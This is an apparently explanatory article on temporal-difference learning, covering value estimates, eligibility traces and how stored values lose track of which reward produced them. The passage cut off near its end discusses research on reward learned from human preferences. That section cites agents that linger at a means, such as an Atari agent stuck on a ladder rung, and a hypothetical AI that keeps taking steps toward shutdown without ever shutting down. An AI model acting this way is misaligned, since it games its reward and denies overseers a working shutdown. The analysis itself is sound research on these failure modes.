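# Temporal-difference learning and the lost sources of state values

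## What is a state's value, and how does temporal-difference learning estimate it?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. A TD method assigns a single number to each situation the agent can be in, estimating how much reward lies ahead. It corrects that number by comparing it with the estimate for the next situation. The number doesn't include which reward it is based on, so an agent can seek out a situation without storing why it was worth reaching.

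The earliest well-known case of temporal-difference (TD) learning is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its score for each board position using the score of the position that followed. Sutton (1988) proved the first formal results about such methods in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Watkins (1989) introduced Q-learning, which applies the same idea to the choice of actions, in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD learning among the starting points of a field that now extends to game-playing networks, drone control and the training of language models on human feedback.

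### States, rewards and returns

A state is whatever the agent can take into account about its situation at one moment, such as a board position or a location in a maze. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward is a single number, which can be negative and in many tasks is zero on most steps. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

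The agent tries to maximise reward over the long run, and the return makes "the long run" precise. The return from a given moment is

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

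The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, averaged over the randomness in both the agent's choices and the world. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both values depend on the policy. In a task that rewards eating, for example, a kitchen has a higher value for an agent that opens the fridge than for one that walks straight out.

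The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next moment. The values of neighbouring states therefore constrain each other, and the Bellman equation expresses the constraint:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′,r|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′,r|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to next state s′ with reward r. The two sums average over all the possibilities. So a state's value is the expected reward on leaving it plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The equation assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

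If we know all the probabilities, we can solve these equations directly, with one equation per state. TD learning is for the more common case in which the probabilities are unknown and the agent has only its own experience to learn from.

### Learning from the outcome, or from the next estimate

The obvious way to learn a value from experience is to visit the state, see what return follows, and move the estimate some way towards it. This is the Monte Carlo update:

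V(s) ← V(s) + α[return − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest return. At α = 1 it moves all the way, and at α = 0.5 it moves halfway. The agent has to wait until the episode (one complete run of the task, such as a game or a trip through a maze) ends to make this update, because it does not have the return before then.

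The simplest TD method, TD(0), waits for one step only:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

TD(0) replaces the return with r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate for the new state. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, δ (delta). A positive δ means that the new estimate of the return is higher than the one made a step earlier. Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, TD(0) updates one estimate towards a target that contains another. This is called bootstrapping.

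Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. The driver predicts the remaining travel time, so elapsed minutes serve as the rewards, without discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects another 15 minutes on the road. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and expects 10 more. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. A Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the driver gets home to calculate the error in the estimate made at the exit, which is 23 − 15 = 8 minutes. A TD learner can calculate an error while the driver is still behind the truck, by adding the 10 minutes elapsed to the 10 still expected and subtracting the original estimate, which gives 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes.

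The missing 3 minutes turn up at the next step. On reaching the home street the driver sees that the stretch behind the truck took 10 minutes, with 3 still to go, against the 10 expected in total. That is a TD error of 3, and the last leg then goes exactly as predicted. The errors of 5, 3 and 0 add up to the Monte Carlo error of 8. This holds in general, as long as the stored values stay fixed during the episode and one discounts each later TD error by γ per step. The two methods work from the same surprises, then, but TD(0) credits each surprise only to the state just left. (Eligibility traces, fading marks on recently visited states, let one TD error reach further back.)

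### A corridor with one reward

In a corridor of three states, S, M and G, an agent always walks from S to M to G and then out. The only reward is a 1 on the step out of G. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives V(G) = 1, V(M) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

TD(0) can estimate these values, starting from zero everywhere with α = 0.5 and updating each state's estimate as the agent leaves it. In episode 1, the step from S to M brings no reward and M's estimate is 0, so S's estimate stays at 0. M's estimate stays at 0 for the same reason. The step out of G brings a reward of 1, so G's estimate rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.5.

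In episode 2, S stays at 0 because M's value is still 0 when the agent moves from S to M. The state after M now has a stored value of 0.5, so M's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and M's value moves halfway there, to 0.225. S first changes in episode 3, when its target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 and its value rises to about 0.101.

The table sets these values beside the ones that Monte Carlo updates would give at the same learning rate.

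| After episode | S, TD(0) | M, TD(0) | G, TD(0) | S, Monte Carlo | M, Monte Carlo | G, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 | 0.759 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

By episode 10, TD(0)'s estimate for S is about 0.77, and it continues to rise slowly towards 0.81. Every update at S used a reward term of zero and the current estimate for M.

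Monte Carlo is faster here because the corridor has a single route and no randomness, so one episode gives the true return from every state. Bootstrapping helps when routes cross. Suppose that a side door, T, also opens onto M, and that the agent has walked the corridor often enough that M's estimated value is roughly 0.9. The first time the agent enters through T, TD(0) raises T's value from 0 to about 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 on the next step. If the reward happens not to appear in that episode, a Monte Carlo learner leaves T at 0. The TD learner has used all the earlier walks from M, though none of them began at T.

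*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) explains that Monte Carlo averages over the routes the agent actually took, while TD learning averages over every route that can be formed by joining parts of those routes where they cross. When the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, TD learning always averages over at least as many routes as Monte Carlo. But TD learning can do worse than Monte Carlo when a neural network or other approximation replaces the table of states. The approximation can treat two different states as alike, such as those on either side of a wall, and bootstrapping then spreads the error much further than Monte Carlo updates would.

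Sutton also made a more practical argument, that TD learning needs less memory and spreads the computation over time. To learn from Saturday's weather in the conventional way, a forecaster has to store the whole week's predictions and correct them all at once. A TD forecaster corrects Monday's prediction on Tuesday. If the forecast chance of rain on Saturday was 50% on Monday and is 75% on Tuesday, the TD forecaster raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains.

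### From values to actions

State values alone do not tell an agent what to do unless it also knows which state each action leads to. Q-learning gets round this by learning a number for each action in each state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

This is the TD(0) update, except that the value of the next state is now the largest Q value stored there, maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), where a′ runs over the actions available in s′. The target is calculated as if the agent will choose as well as it can from the next state on, even if it is still trying actions at random. The agent can therefore learn the values of the best policy while following a different one.

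Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step backwards without a penalty. Once learning has settled, going forward from M has a Q value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going back to S has a Q value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. At M, the agent looks up the two numbers and takes the action with the larger one. It doesn't need a map of the corridor or any idea of what lies beyond the next step. A cached value is a number that an agent stores and looks up like this, without recomputing it from predicted outcomes.

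Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge, with probability 1, to the values of the best policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state forever. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Roughly, the steps must shrink, but slowly enough that the estimate can still reach the correct value. A constant α of 0.5 violates this condition, and does no harm in the corridor only because nothing there is random. The proof covers only estimates kept in a table, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

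Q-learning has no separate policy; the agent chooses actions using its stored values. Actor–critic methods have an actor, which is a policy with adjustable parameters that picks the actions, and a critic, which is a value function that helps to train the actor. After each step, the method computes the TD error, δ, from the critic's estimates. It uses δ to correct the critic's value for the state just left, and to make the action just taken more likely if δ was positive or less likely if it was negative. In episode 2 of the corridor, even though the step from M to G earns no reward, its δ of 0.45 makes the actor more likely to go forward at M. After training, the actor can run without the critic. Some methods never use a critic and train the policy directly on the returns.

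### Worth as a means and worth in itself

Philosophers say that something has instrumental worth if it is worth having as a means to something else, and terminal worth if it is worth having in itself. A bus ticket has instrumental worth, since hardly anyone wants one except to ride the bus.

In reinforcement learning, reward plays the role of terminal worth because the designer stipulates which events are rewarded, and the agent's learning takes that choice as given. Someone who rewards a chess program for each captured piece probably cares about captures only as a means to winning. But the program's learning treats captures as the end itself, so it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

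In the corridor, only the reward of 1 on the step out of G has terminal worth. Being in S, M or G has only instrumental worth, as a way of getting that reward. But V(s) adds the reward on the next step to the discounted value of everything after it, and the sum doesn't show how much came from each. For example, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 on the step out and leads to no further reward has the same V as M, which gives no reward on the step out but leads to G.

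## Where in the update does the source of a value disappear?

The TD(0) rule discards the source of a value in three places. They are easier to see if we rearrange the rule a little:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γV(s′)]

The reward r is a single number, even if the agent receives several kinds of reward at once. The target r + γV(s′) adds this reward to the discounted value of everything expected later. The update then averages the target with the old estimate, using weights α and 1 − α. That estimate came from earlier visits and perhaps from other paths. The stored value therefore doesn't show the type of reward, when it comes or which path leads to it.

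### Adding food to water

Suppose the reward of 1 on the step out of G, in the corridor from S to M to G, is 1 unit of food. In a second corridor with the same layout, that step gives 0.6 units of food and 0.4 units of water. The designer counts a unit of either as a reward of 1, so the agent receives r = 1 in both corridors.

| State | Food corridor: value from food | Mixed corridor: value from food | Mixed corridor: value from water | V in both corridors |
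|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.81 | 0.486 | 0.324 | 0.81 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| G | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The value can always be split into food and water parts, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Anyone who knows the rewards in the mixed corridor can calculate the split. But the agent stores only the total in the last column, and its estimates for the two corridors also match at every stage of learning because each update uses the same r in both.

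This loss happens before the TD update, when the designer's reward function adds the rewards for food and water together. The agent may see the water, but TD(0) uses what the agent sees only to identify the state. If someone moves a fully trained agent from the food corridor to the mixed one, the TD error on the step out of G is 1 − 1 = 0, and no value changes.

### Adding up over time

Even with only one type of reward, you can't tell from the sum r + γV(s′) when the reward comes. At γ = 0.9, the value of S would also be 0.81 if the agent received 0.45 on the next step and 0.4 on the one after.

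The same thing has already happened inside V(s′), because it is also an estimate of a discounted sum. By the time the food at the end of the corridor affects the estimate for S, the rule has discounted it twice and added it to any other rewards along the way.

### Averaging over paths

Suppose G has two exits, each taken with probability one half. If one exit gives 2 units of food and the other gives nothing, V(G) is 1, the same as if both exits gave 1 unit of food. If one exit gives 1 unit of food and the other gives 1 unit of water, V(G) is again 1.

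Monte Carlo averages over paths as well, but TD learning adds routes joined together from different walks. To show where these enter, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* expands the TD target by replacing each stored value with the average it stands for:

Monte Carlo target: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

TD target: r₁ + γE[r₂] + γ²E[E[r₃]] + …

Here E means an average over paths. Only r₁ is sure to come from the path the agent is on. The second term averages over every path that crosses the current path at the next state, and the third term averages over the paths that cross those. So when the agent enters by the side door T and steps into M, the target for T already includes reward from food that the agent found on walks from S.

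Q-learning's target uses only the highest-valued action in the next state, so it doesn't average over the agent's worse choices. It still averages over the randomness of the environment, and the best action's Q value is still a single number that doesn't record which later outcomes contributed to it.

### Waiting longer before bootstrapping

TD(0) looks one step ahead before it falls back on a stored value. An n-step return looks further:

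n-step return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where sₙ is the state the agent reaches after n steps. With n = 2, α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero, the first walk down the corridor raises G to 0.5 and M to 0.45, because the reward lies within two steps of M. S stays at 0. With n = 3 the reward is within reach of S as well, which rises to 0.405. The agent has to wait n steps before it can make each update, and it catches up on the last few after the episode ends.

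The agent can average the returns for all n instead of choosing one. The λ-return gives the one-step return a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step return (1 − λ)λ, the three-step return (1 − λ)λ², and so on. The full return gets the remaining weight. From S with λ = 0.5, the one-step return gets a weight of 0.5, the two-step return 0.25 and the full return 0.25. The method is TD(0) at λ = 0 and Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The slides *Eligibility Traces*, which accompany a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compare settings on a random walk with 19 states. Intermediate values of λ gave the smallest errors over the first ten episodes.

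Looking more steps ahead puts more actual rewards into the target and makes it depend less on stored values. The agent still loses track of where the value came from, because it adds the rewards together and stores only the total.

### Eligibility traces and TD(λ)

The λ-return has a practical drawback, which is that the agent must wait for the future before it can compute it. TD(λ) gets nearly the same result by working backward. It keeps an eligibility trace e(s) for every state and makes two changes on each step:

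e(s) ← γλe(s), plus 1 if s is the state the agent is leaving

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s), for every state s

At each step, all traces decay by the factor γλ, the current state's trace increases by 1, and every state's value then changes in proportion to the TD error and that state's trace.

On the first walk down the corridor with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the TD errors on leaving S and M are zero, so no value changes. When the agent leaves G, the TD error δ is 1 and the traces are 0.81 for S, 0.9 for M and 1 for G. This one update sets G to 0.5, M to 0.45 and S to 0.405, the same values as a Monte Carlo update.

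| After episode 1 | S | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| λ = 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

At the moment of the surprise, the traces record which earlier states will share the error and in what proportion, but not whether the error came from food or water. In the mixed corridor, the traces at that moment are the same 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error is also the same.

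The trace does not distinguish a reward from a change in predicted value. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves a state with an estimated value of 0 gets a TD error of 0.45 if it receives a reward of 0.45 and the episode ends. It gets the same error if it receives no reward and arrives in a state with an estimated value of 0.5. TD(λ) passes both errors back to earlier states in the same way.

Provenance requires following a state forward to its rewards, but the trace leads from an error back to the states that preceded it. The standard algorithm also sets every trace to zero at the start of each episode, so only the values carry over between episodes.

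Even within an episode, a large trace means that a visit was recent, not necessarily that it mattered. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), which proposes a different way of assigning credit, criticises traces for relying on recency. With γ = λ = 0.9, a state that the agent left 20 steps before the surprise receives about 1.5% of the error, even if the decision there was what led to the reward.

### What the backward view adds up

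The algebra behind TD(λ) shows what a fuller record would contain. For λ = 1, with the values held fixed until the episode ends, *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) presents the equivalence as a double sum evaluated in two orders.

TD errors can be arranged in a grid with a row for each visited state and a column for each error. The cell where a state meets a later error contains that error, discounted by the number of steps between them. Each row adds up to the full return minus the state's old value, which is the Monte Carlo error. TD(λ) produces the same row totals one column at a time, by adding each new error to all the rows above it.

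For the drive home, the row for the highway exit contains 5, 3 and 0 minutes, which total 8. The cells show that the truck accounted for 5 of the 8 minutes. Once the learner has added them, only the 8 is left, and the next drive adds to it again. An agent could keep track of time by storing the whole grid, but the memory it needs would grow with every episode. It would still need separate grids for food and water.

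### Generalized advantage estimation

Actor–critic methods often use the same weighting to train the actor. What the actor needs is the advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it as a fading sum of TD errors:

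advantage estimate = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the TD error on the step that follows the action, δ₂ the one after it, and so on. They used it to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run.

At λ = 0 the estimate is the next TD error alone. It has little noise but is biased if the critic's values are wrong. At λ = 1 the errors add up to the full return minus V(s), which removes the critic's bias but adds the noise of every later step. Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate settings of λ worked best.

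In the corridor with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95 and a critic that starts at zero, the first walk gives advantage estimates of 1 for the step out of G, 0.855 for the step from M and 0.731 for the step from S. These estimates measure how far events depart from the critic's predictions. Once the critic is correct, every TD error is zero, and so is every advantage estimate, even though the food is still there. An actor that has learned to walk forward then gets no further signal about the food, let alone about which kind of reward it was.

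Schulman and colleagues also define a quantity that would keep the time of each reward. Their response function, χ(l), is the expected reward l steps after taking an action, minus the expected reward at that same moment if the policy chooses as usual. The advantage is the discounted sum of the response function over all delays:

advantage = χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …

With γ = 0.9, an action that brings an extra reward of 0.9 immediately and an action that brings an extra reward of 1 one step later both have an advantage of 0.9. The response function distinguishes them, but Schulman and colleagues introduce it only to analyse the bias that γ and λ cause. The training algorithm computes only the total advantage, not the contribution from each time step.

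### Is bootstrapping to blame?

The source of a value can disappear even without bootstrapping, which updates one guess from another. Monte Carlo does not bootstrap, but it also stores one number per state, and its estimates are the same in the food corridor and the mixed one after any number of walks.

An agent can also bootstrap without losing the type of reward. It could keep two numbers for each state, one for food and one for water, and bootstrap each from its counterpart in the next state. In the mixed corridor, it would learn 0.486 for food and 0.324 for water in S. An agent can lose the source even without bootstrapping, so the loss comes from summarising the future in a single number.

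Bootstrapping does change how far an update is from the reward behind it. Suppose the agent keeps a log of every update to S in the food corridor. Under Monte Carlo, each entry lists a return that includes the unit of food from that same walk. Under TD(0), each entry lists a reward of zero plus a number copied from M. To find the food, a reader would have to trace M's number, and then G's, through updates from earlier episodes.

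A state can therefore gain value from updates that contain no reward, as the side door T did the first time the agent used it.

### Values divorced from outcomes

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives the best-known statement of this loss. It models how animals choose between habit and planning, with habits using cached values. Daw, Niv and Dayan write that these values take little computation to use but are inflexible: "the values are divorced from the outcomes themselves".

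Their main example is a hungry rat that presses a lever to release food into a tray (the magazine) and then enters the tray to eat. In their model, value is the probability of eventually getting food. After training, pressing the lever at the start and entering the tray once the food has dropped both have a cached value of 1, although pressing is a step further from the food. Both values would also be 1 for a different food. A planner would instead store that pressing leads to food in the tray and that entering the tray leads to eating. It would then compute the value of pressing from these links whenever it had to choose.

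Daw and colleagues use "divorced" to mean that a cached value does not change *immediately* when the outcome becomes better or worse, because nothing in the number links it to that outcome. The value still comes from outcomes, since the rat would never have learned a value of 1 without being fed, and further experience can correct it. The claim also covers only one system in the brain. They propose that a second system plans ahead and does predict the particular food.

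Daw and colleagues distinguish bootstrapping from caching, and say that bootstrapping's drawbacks are error and delay. Information about a change takes many trials to spread back through the states, whereas a planner can use it at once.

Other writers define the cached value in much the same way. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018), in *Does the Dopaminergic Error Signal Act Like a Cached-Value Prediction Error?*, describe it as how good a reward is to the subject, without its identity or sensory properties. They add that a cue can acquire such a value without the subject forming any explicit association between the cue and the reward. (They go on to dispute that dopamine works only in this way.)

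### Traces that outlast the episode

An ordinary eligibility trace covers only the states the agent has visited in the current episode. If the agent reached G through S, a prediction error at G doesn't update the value of T, even though T leads to G just as reliably. Two later methods fix this by learning, over many episodes, which states tend to precede others. Because they store more than a decaying record of recent visits, they are a natural place to look for a trace that restores the source of a value.

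Pitis (2018), in *Source Traces for Temporal Difference Learning*, starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, written for all states at once:

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

Here v is the list of state values and r is the list of expected rewards on leaving each state. P is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere). The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor matrix. Its entry for a pair of states is the expected discounted number of visits to the second if the agent starts from the first. Pitis's source trace for G is that matrix's column for G, which gives the weight of G's reward in the value of every state.

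van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, use an average instead. Their expected trace for G is the mean of all the ordinary traces the agent has had on reaching G. If half of all walks begin at S and half at T, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the three kinds of trace at G compare as follows.

| State | Eligibility trace on a walk from S | Expected trace | Source trace |
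|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| T | 0 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected trace for T is half its source trace because only half of the walks to G pass through T. The source trace describes what happens when the agent starts at T, regardless of how often it starts there.

In one experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent move randomly down or right across a grid, with a one-in-five chance of a reward at the far corner. The first reward came in episode 7. TD(0) updated only the value of the last state, while TD(λ) updated the values of the states on that episode's path. The expected trace also updated the values of states visited in the six earlier episodes, none of which had ended in a reward. This clearly speeds up learning, but it makes the source of a value even harder to trace, because a state can now gain value in an episode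 that never visits it.

The expected trace cannot restore the source to the values. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, when the states have the Markov property, an update with the exact expected trace is the same on average as one with the ordinary trace, and usually less noisy. It therefore leads to the same values as TD(λ), and those values are the same in the food corridor and the mixed one. Any extra information has to be in the trace, which contains earlier states but no rewards.

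Source traces come closer. If the agent also keeps the list of expected rewards r, it can write out the value of S in the food corridor as a sum over places:

V(S) = 1 × r(S) + 0.9 × r(M) + 0.81 × r(G) = 0 + 0 + 0.81

The sum shows that all of S's value comes from G. Pitis suggests that an agent with such a map could answer questions like "What is likely to cause X?", as a step towards explaining its actions, but leaves the idea to future work. His algorithm for learning values uses the map only to spread TD errors and doesn't need to store r.

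The map still doesn't show when the reward comes. An entry of 0.81 can mean a visit that is certain to happen two steps from now or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step. The map is also large. Pitis tested it on a grid of 1,000 states, for which a full map has a million entries, compared with a thousand state values. But the agent learned faster with it. Without replaying past experience, TD(0) needed 979,000 steps to reach the strictest of three error targets, while TD Source-SR, one of his source-trace methods, needed 335,000. The map also changes whenever the policy changes, and Pitis warns that it becomes harder to interpret when states are represented by shared features instead of separately, as in a neural network.

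The sum doesn't distinguish types of reward, since its last term is 0.81 × 1 in both corridors. To split that 1 into 0.6 of food and 0.4 of water, the agent would have to receive the two amounts separately and keep a list of expected rewards for each.

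## When does the missing source change what an agent does?

Losing the source of a value doesn't make an agent perform worse as long as the rewards and the surroundings stay the same. If its Q-values are exactly those of the best policy, the agent can take the action with the largest Q-value in every state and collect as much reward, on average, as any agent could. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that this works because the Q-values already contain the results of looking ahead.

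One of the chapter's examples is a grid of 25 cells, two of which are special. Any move from cell A earns 10 and puts the agent four cells down, while any move from cell B earns 5 and puts it two cells down. With γ = 0.9, B has a value of 19.4 under the best policy. B's own reward accounts for 5 of that, and the agent's later trips to A account for the other 14.4. An agent in the corner next to B steps into B and then heads for A by always taking the action with the largest Q-value, without any record that most of B's value comes from A.

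Exact values also keep the agent from lingering in a state because its value is high. Suppose that the agent in the corridor from S to M to G can wait in any state for no reward. At G, waiting has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and leaving has a Q-value of 1, so the agent leaves. (Without discounting the two would tie, and the values alone would not tell it to go.)

### Two agents with the same values

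The loss affects an agent's choices when one source of reward stops mattering. Suppose one agent learns in the food corridor, and a second learns in a corridor where the step out of G gives 1 unit of water instead. Each agent can also leave S by a side exit, for a reward of 0.5 unrelated to food or water. Both learn that walking on from S is worth 0.81, so neither takes the side exit.

Now the designer stops counting food as a reward. The first agent should switch to the side exit, and the second should carry on as before. But the two agents have the same numbers, so at first they both walk down the corridor. Telling the first agent about the change would not help, because none of its numbers stands for food.

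The first agent has to find out by walking. With Q-learning and α = 0.5, its values for going forward fall like this:

| Walks since the change | S | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

The agent makes five unrewarded walks before the value at S drops below 0.5 and it takes the side exit. An agent that kept separate values for food and water could have switched at once by ignoring the food value. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by making one food unappealing to them.

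The penalty is as small as five walks only because the agent keeps walking the whole corridor. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a harsher test for artificial agents, in which the new experience comes from one small area. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. In the simplified test, an agent can end an episode at either of two places. The reward is 4 at the first and 2 at the second, so from almost everywhere the best policy is to go to the first. The reward at the first place then drops to 1, and for a while the agent trains only in a zone around it. An agent inside that zone can't leave without ending the episode.

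Wan and colleagues tested whether agents that started elsewhere would now go to the second place. Sarsa(λ), a TD method that learns Q-values with eligibility traces, still went to the first and collected a reward of 1 instead of 2. While training inside the zone, it never entered from outside, so no TD error reached the outside states, however long it trained. The agents recovered when training covered the whole grid again.

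### When the value becomes part of the reward

In both tests, the agent treats a value as a prediction of reward, and experience eventually corrects it. Experience no longer does so if someone makes the value part of the reward.

In the corridor with waiting allowed, suppose the designer adds V(s) to the reward for every step the agent spends in state s, to encourage it along the way. Leaving G immediately now earns 1 for the food and 1 for the step spent there, a total of 2. Waiting at G forever earns 1 per step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy is therefore to walk to G and stay there, without ever getting the food. More experience won't lead the agent to leave, because the reward for each step at G really is 1.

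A small addition does no harm here. If the designer adds only a fraction c of the value, waiting forever is worth 10c and leaving is worth 1 + c, so the agent waits only if c is more than 1/9. This threshold depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it falls to 1/99.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask what makes an agent this sensitive. They call the error conflating reward and value, or treating an instrumental goal as a terminal one. Their example has three states:

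- the common state, with a reward of 0, where an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε;
- the instrumental goal, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
- the terminal goal, with a large reward M, which sends the agent back to the common state.

A policy's score here is its average reward per step, without discounting. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average for a round trip and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step.

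Suppose the reward function is wrong in one place and gives 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. That is only a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal, but staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step, while a round trip yields 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

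Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, β, by writing the faulty reward as a mixture:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

(The definition also allows rescaling the faulty reward or adding a constant to it, since neither changes which policy is best.) Because there is no discounting, a state's value here is the total reward above the long-run average that the agent can expect from it. With the same M and ε, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, although its reward is 1 lower. A mixture with just over 2% value is therefore enough to make staying the best policy. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it shrinks as the terminal goal becomes more rewarding and harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst policy.

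They trace this to two features of the environment. Some states give high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and other states have high value and are easy to revisit but give rewards well below the average. The corridor has both features, since the agent can collect the food only once and can wait at G indefinitely. Discounting makes the corridor less sensitive, because at γ = 0.9 even an endless wait counts only as much as ten undiscounted steps.

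### How human judgements put value into the reward

A designer who knows about this could leave V(s) out. But developers often learn the reward function from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. In a common method, popularised by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward function that gives more reward to the preferred clips.

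People choosing between clips care about where a clip is heading as well as the reward inside it. Someone who compares a clip of the agent stepping from S to M with a clip of it waiting at S will probably prefer the first, though neither contains any food. If the method assumes that the choice depends only on the reward inside the clips, it can explain this preference only by giving M a higher reward than S. The choice shows that the person prefers M but not what M is good for, and a stored value leaves out the same information.

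Marklund and colleagues work out what happens if people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of its last state. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so the method learns value instead of reward. In the three-state example, maximising this learned reward gives the worst policy even if the terminal goal isn't especially rewarding. At ε = 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

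Some evidence of this comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave the agent reward for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. That case is less clear, since the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the reward function also rewarded near misses, which is a different fault.

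Their other cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to delay a compulsion, such as handwashing, for longer and longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the most rewarding policy might be to repeat a one-minute exercise forever. In another, people want an AI system to shut down, and its reward function rewards steps toward shutdown. The system then has a reason to keep taking steps without ever shutting down. This differs from the usual worry about shutdown, in which an agent stays on because it needs to be running to achieve something else.

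The proof that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant holds beyond the three-state example, but the proofs that conflation leads to the worst policy apply only to that example. Marklund and colleagues don't expect a real learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari runs show that an agent can get stuck at a means, but they don't show how often this happens in other settings.

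One possible remedy is to learn the two quantities separately. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method that fits a reward function and a value function to people's choices, scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The agent can then maximise the learned reward alone. However, the separation would have to be very good if a 2% mixture is enough to cause the damage.

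### Adding value without changing the best policy

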